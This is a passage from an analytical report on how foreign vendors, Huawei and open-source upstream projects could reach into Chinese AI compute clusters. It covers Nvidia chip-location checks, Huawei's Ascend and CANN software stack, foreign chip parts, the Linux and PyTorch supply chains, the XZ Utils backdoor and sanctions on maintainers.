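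The association had a stronger case when it called the technology untested. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, far fewer than Nvidia recently shipped to China alone in half a year. Most customers enrolled so far presumably had no reason to deceive it, but smugglers would. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location methods can be brittle, and that those relying on a device to report its own location are easy to fool.

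The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than checks built into hardware, but argues that a smuggler with a large data center would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips at once. That is a reasonable defence of an inexpensive first test. The CAIS Action Fund also rightly objects to the demand for proof at global scale before any law takes effect, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. The bill's phased deadlines would let the department begin with a modest requirement and strengthen it later.

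### Trust in the channel

More fundamentally, Nvidia objects to built-in controls of any kind. In his blog post, Reber argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to operate it could use it. His main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It protected users' communications but included a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and only one commercial phone included it.

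This argument is strong against a hardware off switch, because the same models of chip run in American data centers, hospitals and research laboratories, and a stolen command could do more harm in the United States than in China. It is much weaker against location checks that customers know about, because a signal that only reports where a chip is cannot stop the chip from working. Reber similarly distinguishes hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence was closer to the second kind before Nvidia made it compulsory for some customers, though they can still read the agent's code.

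A location check adds software and keys that an attacker might exploit. Supporters answer that AI chips already transmit a lot of data about their condition, and that adding location would take little technical change. The June text would require the Commerce Department to study whether any stronger mechanism would introduce new vulnerabilities. The study would not remove the risk, but officials would have to examine it before going further.

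The Chinese regulator has better grounds for worrying about what the US might require next. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives the same account. An American agency might then be able to disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Congress has not passed anything like this, and the H20 was on sale long before Foster's plan. But a Chinese company deciding in 2026 whether to build on Nvidia chips for the next five years could reasonably take the plan into account.

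Using Nvidia's update channel against Chinese customers even once would also make customers in other countries trust it less. A cloud company in France or Malaysia could not be sure that it would never become a target, and it might leave security holes open rather than install Nvidia's fixes.

The H20 dispute suggests that suspicion alone can reduce a vendor's sales, but it is an imperfect test. Beijing already wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. American officials had also publicly described the H20 as an outdated product whose sale would hold back Huawei, and Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply afterwards. It's hard to say how much of the lost demand came from fear of a backdoor.

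Nvidia's sales in China have almost stopped, so the risk of losing them restrains the company less than it used to. The risk of losing customers elsewhere, who buy far more chips, is a stronger restraint.

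## Huawei's Ascend chips and their software

Chinese developers who give up Nvidia most often turn to Huawei, the Shenzhen company that is now China's largest maker of AI accelerators. Huawei writes the firmware, driver and programming tools for its Ascend chips and signs the updates itself. A move to Ascend therefore ends Nvidia's reach in that part of a cluster and gives Huawei at least as much reach. Chinese companies have moved to Ascend much more for running finished models than for training new ones.

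### The 2019 cut-off

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars companies from sending American technology to listed organizations without a licence. Google stopped providing its apps and its licensed version of Android for new Huawei phones. Within days the department issued a temporary licence that let suppliers keep updating phones and networks already in use, and it renewed this licence until August 2020.

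Phones people already owned kept working. New models could use only the open-source core of Android, without Google's app store or maps, and many buyers outside China chose other brands. Huawei lost much less in China, where Google's services were already mostly unavailable. In May 2020 the US government also barred foreign factories from using American equipment to make chips Huawei designed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made the Ascend 910, stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

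Huawei announced the Ascend chips, the CANN software and the MindSpore framework together in October 2018, before these restrictions, and launched its first Ascend chip, the 310, that year. Ascend was a side business until 2019, after which Huawei and its Chinese customers badly needed it. The restrictions also shaped the hardware. Huawei's rotating chairman explained in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), that the company cannot get the most advanced manufacturing and so concentrates on connecting more chips. Huawei began research on UnifiedBus, the connection it uses for this, in 2019.

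### The stack from the chip upwards

| Layer | Who writes and signs it | How changes arrive | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chip | Huawei designs it; outside factories make it | They don't; the circuits are fixed | Nvidia GPU |
| Firmware and driver | Huawei | Huawei's support site or online repository | Nvidia's firmware and driver |
| CANN | Huawei, with outside contributors; Huawei signs its packages | Huawei's packages, or source code | CUDA |
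| MindSpore | An open-source project that Huawei leads | Public code and package repositories | PyTorch |
| SuperPoD | Huawei | Huawei's updates and engineers | Nvidia's NVL72 rack |

Huawei calls its accelerators NPUs (neural processing units). CANN includes libraries of ready-made code, as CUDA does, and a compiler that translates an AI program into instructions for the chip. Developers can use MindSpore to describe and train a model. Many prefer PyTorch, which also runs on CANN, so a company can use Ascend chips without installing MindSpore.

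The top tier consists of linked systems that Huawei calls SuperPoDs, which Xu describes as "a single logical machine" made of many physical ones. The Atlas 900 A3, which Huawei launched in March 2025, joins up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei Cloud rents out a version called CloudMatrix 384. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025 and over 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Those 1,000 systems would contain at least 384,000 chips if each were full.

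Many AI clusters use Nvidia's switches and network cards as well as its accelerators. In a SuperPoD, Huawei supplies both the accelerators and the networking, usually along with its Kunpeng host processors.

### How an update gets to an Ascend chip

Customers choose when to upgrade the firmware and driver on Huawei's NPUs. Under the procedure in Huawei's *Upgrading NPU Firmware and Driver*, an administrator runs one package for the firmware and another for the driver, restarts the server, and checks that the driver has loaded. If it hasn't, the administrator can ask for help on a forum or file a request with Huawei's engineers.

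The packages come from Huawei's enterprise support site along with separate signature files, according to Huawei Cloud's *Obtaining Software Packages*. For CANN, Huawei's *Software Package Preparation* tells customers to verify the signature and not to use a package that fails. This check depends on the customer's staff remembering to do it before installation. A server can also download the driver directly. Huawei's *Installing the NPU Driver (Online Installation Using apt-get)* tells the administrator to first install Huawei's keyring, a file of public keys that the server uses to check that packages are genuine.

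An operator can therefore keep Ascend servers off the internet and update them from an offline mirror, as it could with Nvidia chips, but it may find it harder to leave the firmware alone. Huawei tells customers to look up which driver and firmware go with each version of CANN, and *Installing the NPU Driver, Firmware, and CANN* sets minimum versions of both CANN and the hardware's software for some products. If a new model needs a calculation that only the latest CANN provides, and that version requires newer firmware, the developer has to change the machine's lowest-level software to run the model. Nvidia's CUDA also needs a sufficiently recent driver, but Huawei's software is younger and its customers have more to gain from each release, so they probably upgrade more often.

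A server with Ascend chips can still contain Western hardware and software. Huawei's driver supports Kylin and an operating system from China Mobile, but apt-get is the installer for Debian and Ubuntu, and Ubuntu comes from the British company Canonical. Huawei also publishes its packages for different kinds of host processor, so an Ascend card can run in a server with an Intel processor. Such a server would still get corrections from Intel, and perhaps security fixes from Canonical.

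### What the opening of CANN changed

In August 2025 Huawei promised to open CANN's source code by the end of the year, except for the compiler and the virtual instruction set, an intermediate language between programs and the chip. For those two it would publish only the interfaces, so outsiders can send work to the compiler but can't see how the compiler does it. Huawei could give away the rest because, as Xu put it, the company makes its money from AI hardware.

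At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026, Huawei (2026) announced that it had "fully open-sourced" CANN, and listed components from calculation libraries to programming languages. In September, Huawei (2026) said that a developer community now continues the project's development. The word "fully" goes further than Xu's terms for the compiler. Those terms also left out the firmware and driver, which Huawei distributes separately from CANN.

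Publishing CANN's source code makes an alteration to its libraries harder to hide. Outside engineers can read the code, and a cautious customer can build its own copy. But many customers will install Huawei's finished packages, and they can't be sure a package matches the published code unless someone rebuilds it and compares the two. An alteration in the firmware would be no easier to find than before.

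Huawei's customers are better protected than Nvidia's against losing vendor support. If Huawei stopped updating CANN for the Ascend 910B, a Chinese cloud company could keep the libraries working with newer models. Nvidia's customers would have to write replacements for much of CUDA to do the same. The cloud company still couldn't repair the firmware without Huawei, but old firmware tends to matter less to a developer than software that can't run a new model.

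Outside companies have started to contribute to Ascend's software. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek and Huawei released open-source programming tools for Ascend. Uko reports in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools to reduce reliance* (2026) that the tools build on Huawei's CANN software rather than replace it. According to 凤凰网's *老黄最担心的事还是发生了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the tools include a library for calculations, another for communication between chips, and a design for linking 128 Ascend 950s.

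### Performance and the difficulty of leaving CUDA

Huawei's current generation of chips, the Ascend 950, is far behind Nvidia's best in raw computing speed. The 950DT is the version with faster memory. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, compares it with Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and the much newer B300.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|
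| Calculations per second, 8-bit precision | 1 quadrillion | H100: about twice as many |
| Calculations per second, 4-bit precision | 2 quadrillion | B300: 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | B300: 8 terabytes a second |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | B300: $40,000 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch stored data. On these figures, a dollar spent on a B300 buys about 3.4 times as much 4-bit calculation as one spent on a 950DT, but the same bandwidth. Huawei had not published a price for the 950DT when Epoch AI made the comparison, so the result would change if the chip cost much more or less than $20,000.

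Huawei tries to make up the difference by building larger systems. Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 system and 6.7 times as much computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor, as Huawei counts them, would have about 8.5 times the computing power of an Ascend. Epoch AI objects that the systems aren't directly comparable. In Nvidia's current 72-chip rack, any chip can communicate with any other at full speed, while messages between distant chips in the larger SuperPoD share connections that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows real work.

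The evidence on reliability is thinner and comes mostly from Huawei. The company says its new Atlas 960E SuperPoD replaces 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger units, doubles the time between faults and is available 99.8% of the time. Over a year, that availability would mean about 17.5 hours of downtime. This is encouraging for a 4,096-chip machine, but the figure comes from a launch announcement. Meta's record of faults during the training of Llama 3 is much more informative because it counts interruptions in an actual job. There is no obvious public equivalent for an Ascend cluster of that size.

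Software accounts for some of the performance gap. 凤凰网 estimates that ordinary code may get only half of a chip's possible speed, while well-tuned code can get 80% or 90%. Going from 50% to 85% would make the same chip run 70% faster, so a Chinese developer could gain more from better software than from slightly better hardware. A company that has spent years tuning code for Nvidia also has to start again with slow code when it changes chips.

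Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, it never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This is strong evidence that switching to Ascend was hard for a very capable team in 2025, but weaker evidence about late 2026, because the attempt came before the Ascend 950 and before Huawei opened most of CANN.

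The September tools should make the change easier. One of them adds Ascend support to TileLang, a programming language in which a developer describes a calculation and a compiler works out the details for a particular chip. AI coding tools are also reducing the work of rewriting programs by hand. 송 (2026) notes in a Korean report on the release, *딥시크, 화웨이 어센드용 오픈소스 도구로 쿠다 장벽 겨냥…엔비디아 성능 비교는 빠졌다*, that DeepSeek designed the tools to match its Nvidia tools one for one but published no speed comparison with them.

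### Training on Nvidia, serving on Ascend

Training a large model usually ties up thousands of chips in a single job for weeks or months. Inference, which means answering users with a finished model, is much easier to divide. A company can run copies of the model on separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the rest keep running. The model's design also no longer changes, so engineers can tune the code once and use it for months.

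Ascend chips suit some parts of inference fairly well. A model first reads the user's request, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage and the 950DT for the second, and it also recommends the 950DT for training. The comparison with the B300 suggests that Huawei is most competitive in the second stage, where its chips' slower calculation matters less.

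Huawei had struggled to sell its earlier 910C chip to big private technology firms, but tests of the 950PR went well and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026). DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for the Ascend 950 before releasing the model in April 2026. An unnamed American official has said DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but it is unclear how the official knew.

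DeepSeek's largest reported plan keeps the same division between training and running models. The company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. The chips would run models for users, and DeepSeek currently has no plan to train on them. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* adds that the company still relies on Nvidia for training.

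The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which also relies on Bloomberg, says that nobody has disclosed the number or model of the chips. The two articles may follow different versions of Bloomberg's reporting. The Next Web places the site in Ulanqab, with about one gigawatt of power and partial operation expected in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this.

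Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, so DeepSeek's order of 160,000 would take six months of production at that rate. Huawei could spread deliveries over 2027, since the building isn't due to open before late that year. The order would provide roughly as much 8-bit computing power as 80,000 H100s.

Once the site opened, Nvidia and Huawei could each disrupt a different part of DeepSeek's work. If Washington made Nvidia withdraw support, DeepSeek might have trouble training its next model, but people could still use the current one. A faulty Huawei update could interrupt the service while training continued on Nvidia chips. The interruption would be more visible to DeepSeek's millions of users, but losing Nvidia's support could do more lasting harm.

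Companies have trained models on Ascend. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. In January 2026 the Beijing developer Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend with MindSpore. But Huawei is not a typical customer, since the engineers who wrote the software can work directly with the people who use it, and GLM-Image is much smaller than a leading language model. DeepSeek's experience with R2 is probably a better guide to what other large developers would have faced at the time.

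Huawei wants to change this with its next generation. In September 2026 it said the Ascend 960DT, the training version, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, calculates that the 960DT is three quarters ahead of the previous schedule, though Huawei still can't make enough chips. The 960 should have twice the computing power of the 950, roughly matching an H100. Even if the 960DT arrives on time, the largest developers will probably keep training on their Nvidia chips for another year or two.

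### Foreign parts inside Ascend chips

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contained major parts from outside mainland China. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found compute dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. A die is a single piece of silicon, and high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked dies that sit beside the compute dies in the same package.

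Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Each Ascend 910C accelerator contains two compute dies, so 2 million would be enough for about a million accelerators if all were the right type and none were defective. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

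Its estimate for Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much foreign memory still matters.

| Ascend chips | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese companies can probably make |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

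On these figures, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or 34%, depend on foreign memory. That share should fall as CXMT expands and the stockpile runs out. Huawei is also moving production of the compute dies from TSMC to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which still uses foreign machines.

These parts give their makers almost no reach over an Ascend cluster. TSMC makes a die to Huawei's design, and the finished circuits don't change. The memory stores whatever the Ascend chip sends and doesn't take updates from Samsung. Neither company has a signing key that an Ascend chip would accept or a connection through which it could switch the chip off. If they refused to sell more parts, Huawei could make fewer new accelerators, but the existing ones would keep running with Huawei's updates.

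A maker could in theory tamper with a part before selling it. To tamper with the dies allegedly bought through front companies, TSMC would have had to know they were for Huawei, and the change would have had to go undetected in Huawei's testing. After the sale, the maker couldn't correct a mistake in the change or adapt it to new software, whereas an update channel offers repeated chances to do both.

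A part gives its maker reach into a server if it takes new software from that maker, and the same company may make some parts that do and others that don't. Suppose an Ascend server in Ulanqab contains Samsung memory beside its accelerators and a Samsung solid-state drive. Samsung writes and signs the drive's firmware, so it has some reach over the drive if the operator installs its updates, but it has none over the memory. An inspector who counted foreign parts would treat the two alike and might spend months replacing the harmless memory.

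Foreign memory could still cause trouble when a chip fails. The memory is sealed into the accelerator's package, so the owner usually has to replace the whole accelerator. If Huawei runs out of suitable Samsung memory, replacement 910Cs may become scarce, and owners will have to take parts from other machines or move to a newer model. The stock of working 910Cs would then shrink gradually, without any action by Samsung.

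### One vendor for most of the cluster

A Chinese company that moves entirely to Ascend might get its accelerators, host processors, network connections, drivers and AI framework from Huawei. In an Nvidia cluster, more of these would come from different companies, each with its own engineers and signing keys. A faulty driver from one of them could still stop the cluster, but an attacker who broke into Intel couldn't use Intel's key to sign Nvidia's firmware.

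Huawei may well use different keys for different products too, but it doesn't publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how well it separates them. Even so, it runs the build systems and support sites for all of these products. CrowdStrike's outage came from one vendor's mistake, and Huawei could make a similar one. Ascend operators install the packages themselves, so they would have more chance to try a bad update on a few servers first.

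Huawei's position makes it of obvious interest to foreign intelligence agencies. In 2014, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's headquarters network and copied source code for some of its products. There is no public evidence that the agency changed a Huawei update, and Huawei has had more than a decade to improve its security. But the break-in shows that an American agency could gain access to a Chinese vendor without any American company holding a key. A successful break-in at Huawei would affect more of China's AI computing as more of that computing moves to Ascend.

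Customers also have commercial reasons to worry. Huawei runs a cloud business and trains its own Pangu models, so some of its chip customers compete with it. Chips are scarce, so Huawei has to decide who gets them and whose problems its engineers fix first. Beijing could press Huawei to favour certain companies, and a private developer would have few ways to object.

The larger developers are pursuing alternatives to Huawei's chips. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head sell other Chinese accelerators, though in much smaller numbers. The Next Web reports that DeepSeek is working with SMIC on its own inference chip. TileLang may also help, because it supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips as well as Ascend. A developer that rewrites its CUDA code in TileLang to use Ascend will have less to rewrite if it later leaves Huawei.

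## Open-source code that Chinese AI systems still take from abroad

A cluster built entirely from Huawei hardware still runs a lot of software that Huawei did not write. Its operating system almost certainly contains the Linux kernel, and the researchers who use it probably build their models in PyTorch, which began at Meta. Both are open source, so anyone can read, copy and change the code. Programmers call a project the "upstream" of any product that takes code from it. A product can count as domestic under Xinchuang and still get new upstream code every week.

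### Foreign code in domestic products

The engineers who maintain openEuler's kernel label each change by origin. In the kernel's public repository, many recent fixes carry the label "stable inclusion" and a link to the original on the Linux project's site. Other changes come from Huawei, including work on a driver for UnifiedBus, the connection inside its SuperPoDs. American companies also take part. AMD employees adapted features from newer Linux versions, and an Intel employee helped review a security fix that a Huawei engineer then approved.

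PyTorch runs on Ascend chips through an adapter called TorchNPU. PyTorch's *Facilitating New Backend Integration by PrivateUse1* describes a slot reserved for outside chipmakers, which TorchNPU uses to send calculations to the Ascend chip. Users still need PyTorch itself. According to the instructions in Ascend's *TorchNPU*, they should download it from PyTorch's own site, in the version without Nvidia's code, and then install the adapter from PyPI. An American non-profit runs PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, so customers get Huawei's adapter through an American service unless they use a Chinese mirror.

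Huawei also has to keep up with design decisions made elsewhere. PyTorch 2.13 removed some internal functions, though not to target Huawei. According to the release notes in PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.13.0*, outside adapters that used those functions will no longer compile. An adapter's engineers have to fix such breaks before their customers can move to the new version.

### One fix on its way to a cluster

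A small repair from 2026 shows how upstream code gets into a Chinese system. Yiming Qian reported a fault in the part of the kernel that lets programs use its encryption functions. A very large input could make a size calculation overflow. The fix then went through five stages:

1. Herbert Xu, who maintains the kernel's encryption code, approved a fix that limits the size of the input, and it went into the main version of Linux.
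2. The team that looks after older versions copied it into Linux 6.6.141. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*, this team may take a few days to accept a fix, and other developers and the maintainer of that part of the kernel then review it.
3. Wang Hai, a Huawei engineer, copied the fix into openEuler's version of the 6.6 kernel and recorded where it came from.
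4. openEuler's release teams build, test and sign a package for one of their regular updates.
5. The cluster's operator copies the package to an offline mirror, tries it on a few servers and restarts the rest when their jobs allow.

From the third stage on, Chinese engineers can refuse the change or hold it back, and they do check what they take. In another case, they removed an upstream patch they had already added after finding that it would crash openEuler's kernel, which lacked an earlier change the patch relied on. But a deliberate flaw that looks like ordinary code is much harder to notice than a crash.

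The upstream project can't check everything closely either. In *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,251 changes from 2,362 developers in one release cycle of about nine weeks. A maintainer has to accept every change, but only 54% of the changes carried a note that someone had reviewed them.

PyTorch changes take longer to reach an Ascend cluster because the adapter has to be updated afterward. The dates for version 2.12 come from PyTorch's published release schedule, its announcement (PyTorch, 2026) and the release history in Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* (2026).

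| Stage for PyTorch 2.12 | Date in 2026 | Who can stop or delay a change |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for new code | 10 April | PyTorch's reviewers and automatic tests |
| Project sets the release version apart | 13–15 April | Release team |
| Final test version | Week of 27 April | Anyone who tries it |
| PyTorch 2.12 released | 13 May | Users who prefer an older version |
| Adapter's test version | 14 May | Huawei's engineers |
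| Finished adapter | 27 July | Huawei's engineers |
| Installation on the cluster | Operator's choice | The operator |

A change that made the April deadline therefore had no finished adapter for 108 days. An operator can wait much longer, because in October 2026 Huawei was still updating the adapter for PyTorch 2.7.1, which it first supported in test form in June 2025.

### How this differs from a vendor's channel

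A government can pressure Nvidia over its drivers, but no single company owns Linux. An American agency that wanted to alter Linux would need a contributor whom the maintainers trusted, and the change would be recorded in a public archive under a contributor's name.

A foreign attacker who got a harmful change past the upstream reviewers, though, would not need a Chinese signing key. openEuler would copy the change and sign it with its own key, and the servers would accept it as genuine.

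As with Nvidia's drivers, the main drawback for the attacker is that everyone would get the same code. Nearly all AI servers in the United States also run Linux, as do the computers of its banks and much of its military.

Public code gives less protection when users install it as a prebuilt package. As with CANN, few PyTorch users check that the package matches the published code. PyPI can record how a developer built a package, but Huawei uploaded version 2.14.0 of its adapter without that record. PyPI also warns that it doesn't audit the packages it distributes. A download site could in principle give Chinese visitors a different file from everyone else. That would make it more like a vendor's channel, but comparing copies would reveal the difference.

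### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known attempt to put a harmful change into Linux systems through open-source code came in 2024 and targeted XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in nearly every Linux system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on the tools for several years, gained the right to publish new versions, and added a backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On an affected machine, the backdoor could give an attacker control through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

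Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* describes how the malicious code was hidden in disguised test files. Only the download package contained the complete code, so someone who read just the public repository would have missed part of it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while looking into odd behaviour on a test version of Debian, a widely used Linux system. He reported it to a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024, according to Rapid7's *Backdoored XZ Utils (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024). That was about five weeks after version 5.6.0 came out. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and a few systems that take new software quickly, but not Red Hat's commercial product.

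openEuler (2024) reported that none of its versions was affected, because it was still using XZ 5.2.5. It began checking on 28 March, a day before Freund's public message, so it may have had an early warning. The affected systems in AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)*, from a South Korean security company, include no Chinese ones, but AhnLab may not have checked Kylin, UOS or deepin. Those systems probably escaped in their stable versions, which tend to use older software, but only openEuler's case is clear.

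The XZ backdoor is mixed evidence about how safe open source is. The attack took years to prepare and was exposed within weeks of its release, because an outsider was free to investigate. But the project's own review had missed it, and the discovery owed a lot to luck. Nobody knows how many similar attempts have gone unnoticed. Whoever was behind the name Jia Tan has not been publicly identified, though many researchers suspect a state because the attacker was so patient.

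Vetting contributors isn't getting easier. Linux 7.0 had 489 first-time contributors, and Corbet could not identify the employer behind 11.7% of the changes. He suspects that AI tools are helping many of the newcomers.

Attackers have also targeted AI developers directly. In January 2025, someone uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI under names resembling DeepSeek's, and people in the United States and China downloaded them.

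### The cost of waiting

openEuler's older version of XZ protected it in 2024, but waiting can also leave a system exposed. The Linux project fixed a flaw nicknamed Copy Fail in its main version on 1 April 2026, and the flaw became widely known on 29 April. It lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) reported on 30 April that the flaw affected every mainstream Linux system with a kernel built since 2017, that a working attack program was public, and that no distributor had yet shipped a repaired kernel.

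Chinese and Western users were in much the same position. The Chinese deepin community, whose operating system is closely related to UOS, told users that all unpatched copies of its current version were vulnerable. It released a fix for one of the system's two kernels, but users of the other had to wait for a system update. Huawei's *Statement on Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431) "Copy Fail" on Linux Kernel* (2026) reports that the company investigated its products in early May. It also warns that an attacker could break out of a container, the sealed-off space in which cloud companies run a customer's programs. This makes the flaw serious for AI clusters that several customers share.

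For four weeks the fix was public but few people understood its importance. Any intelligence agency that watched the Linux project closely could have worked out the flaw and used it against Chinese servers, and China's agencies could have done the same to American ones.

### The removal of Russian maintainers

Nobody can take back open-source code once it is released, but a project can restrict who maintains it. In October 2024 the Linux project removed nearly a dozen developers with Russian ties from its list of maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept in each part of the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who made the change, cited only "various compliance requirements", according to The Insider's *I'm Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?*.

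James Bottomley, another kernel developer, later apologized for how the project had handled the dismissals and explained that the maintainers' employers were under US sanctions. heise's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* points out that people don't need to be maintainers to write code for Linux. OpenTofu, a tool for managing cloud systems, went further in August 2024 by blocking Russian internet addresses and banning Russian developers from contributing, according to The New Stack's *Open Source Is Not Local Source, and the Case for Global Cooperation* (2025).

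The effects took a while to show. Serge Semin, one of the removed maintainers, had written most of the kernel's support for Russia's Baikal processors. Nobody took over his work, and in April 2026 the project started deleting the code from Linux 7.1. It's FOSS's *Russian Baikal CPUs Are Losing Their Place in the Linux Kernel* advises owners of these chips to stay on Linux 6.18 or earlier. Their machines still work, but will eventually need security fixes adapted by hand. The loss of its maintainer was only part of Baikal's problem, because sanctions had already cut it off from its manufacturer and the chips are rare even in Russia.

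### What US rules would allow against Huawei

Huawei is on different American lists, so the Linux developers have not treated it this way. The Entity List, to which Huawei was added in 2019, restricts exports. But US export rules do not apply to software that anyone can freely obtain and pass on, as the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains. The exemption covers finished programs as well as source code, although some projects with unusual encryption must take an extra step. The foundation, an American non-profit that supports Linux and PyTorch, knows of no plan to change the exemption.

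The removed Russians worked for companies on the Treasury Department's SDN List, or for firms that those companies owned or controlled. Americans may not do business with anyone on that list, and the sanctions have no blanket exemption for public code. Huawei is on a different Treasury list, which restricts investment. Asked about this, Bottomley (2024) said a company not on the SDN List was "not a problem", but called this a personal rule of thumb, not legal advice.

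The table compares Huawei's current position with what would probably happen if the Treasury added it to the SDN List. It draws mainly on the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), which cautions that the Treasury has never given clear guidance on open source.

| Activity | Huawei now | If Huawei were on the SDN List |
|---|---|---|
| Download published code | Allowed | Probably still allowed, as "informational material" |
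| Send in a fix for a general fault | Allowed | Probably allowed if nobody asked for it |
| Discuss and improve a fix with American developers | Allowed in public | Risky for the Americans |
| Add support for Huawei's own chips | Allowed | Probably not |
| Serve as a maintainer | Allowed | No |

The fourth row would matter most to AI computing. Huawei would have to keep the code for new Kunpeng processors in its own version of Linux and adapt it each time the main version changed. Huawei is far better prepared for this than Baikal was, because openEuler already carries a lot of Huawei code and has a large team, but the task would still take engineers away from other work.

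Some people have asked for Huawei's removal. Days after the Russians lost their positions, Quake Wang proposed a change, *Remove Huawei*, that would have deleted 41 lines from the list of maintainers. Huawei's engineers were still contributing in 2026. Ts'o (2024), who maintains one of the kernel's main file systems, called them valued members of that project but added that circumstances might change if China attacked Taiwan. A war over Taiwan would also give Washington the most reason to use every kind of reach it had, so Chinese planners can't assume that present practice would continue.

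### GitHub and Chinese code hosts

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts PyTorch and most other AI projects. In 2019 it cut off private and paid services for users in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Crimea, but generally left public code available. It restored full service in Iran in 2021 after obtaining a US licence. In 2022 it suspended accounts connected to sanctioned Russian companies. It has never imposed a general block on Chinese users.

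If it did, China would lose fairly little code, because Chinese companies and universities hold many full copies of repositories, each containing the project's history as well as its current version. Chinese developers would lose access to the discussions, bug reports and accounts they use to work with foreigners. They could still get new versions through other countries.

Chinese developers have built alternatives to GitHub, at first mostly because connections to it were slow and sometimes blocked on the Chinese side. The best-known domestic host is Gitee. Huawei develops TorchNPU on another, GitCode, and keeps a copy on GitHub. openEuler also publishes its kernel on GitCode, and belongs to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese body that gives projects a legal home outside the United States. The domestic hosts also carry political risks. In 2022 Gitee's staff began reviewing projects before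 making them public, and some developers found their work hidden without warning.

Hosting code in China makes it harder for anyone abroad to cut off delivery, but it doesn't change who wrote the code. A university mirror of PyPI will also copy any malicious package published there.

### China's weight in upstream projects

Taking part in upstream projects gives Chinese companies a say in them and a chance to catch problems early. It's FOSS's *Guess Who Contributed the Most to Linux Kernel 5.10 Development?* reported that Huawei made more changes to that version, released in 2020, than any other company. Its share was 8.9%. LWN put Huawei's share at 2.5% for version 6.15, in May 2025, and it was 2.0%, or 291 changes, for Linux 7.0, in April 2026. Intel made 10.8% of the changes to Linux 7.0 and Google 7.5%. No other Chinese company was among the 20 most active groups of contributors.

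These shares are a rough guide, because a company can make hundreds of tiny corrections or one important change. Some Chinese engineers also contribute from private email addresses. Even so, the rest of the world made nearly 50 times as many changes as Huawei in that release. China wouldn't need them all, since many are for hardware it doesn't use, but a Chinese version of Linux that stopped taking upstream code would soon fall behind on security fixes.

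### A state channel or a shared weakness

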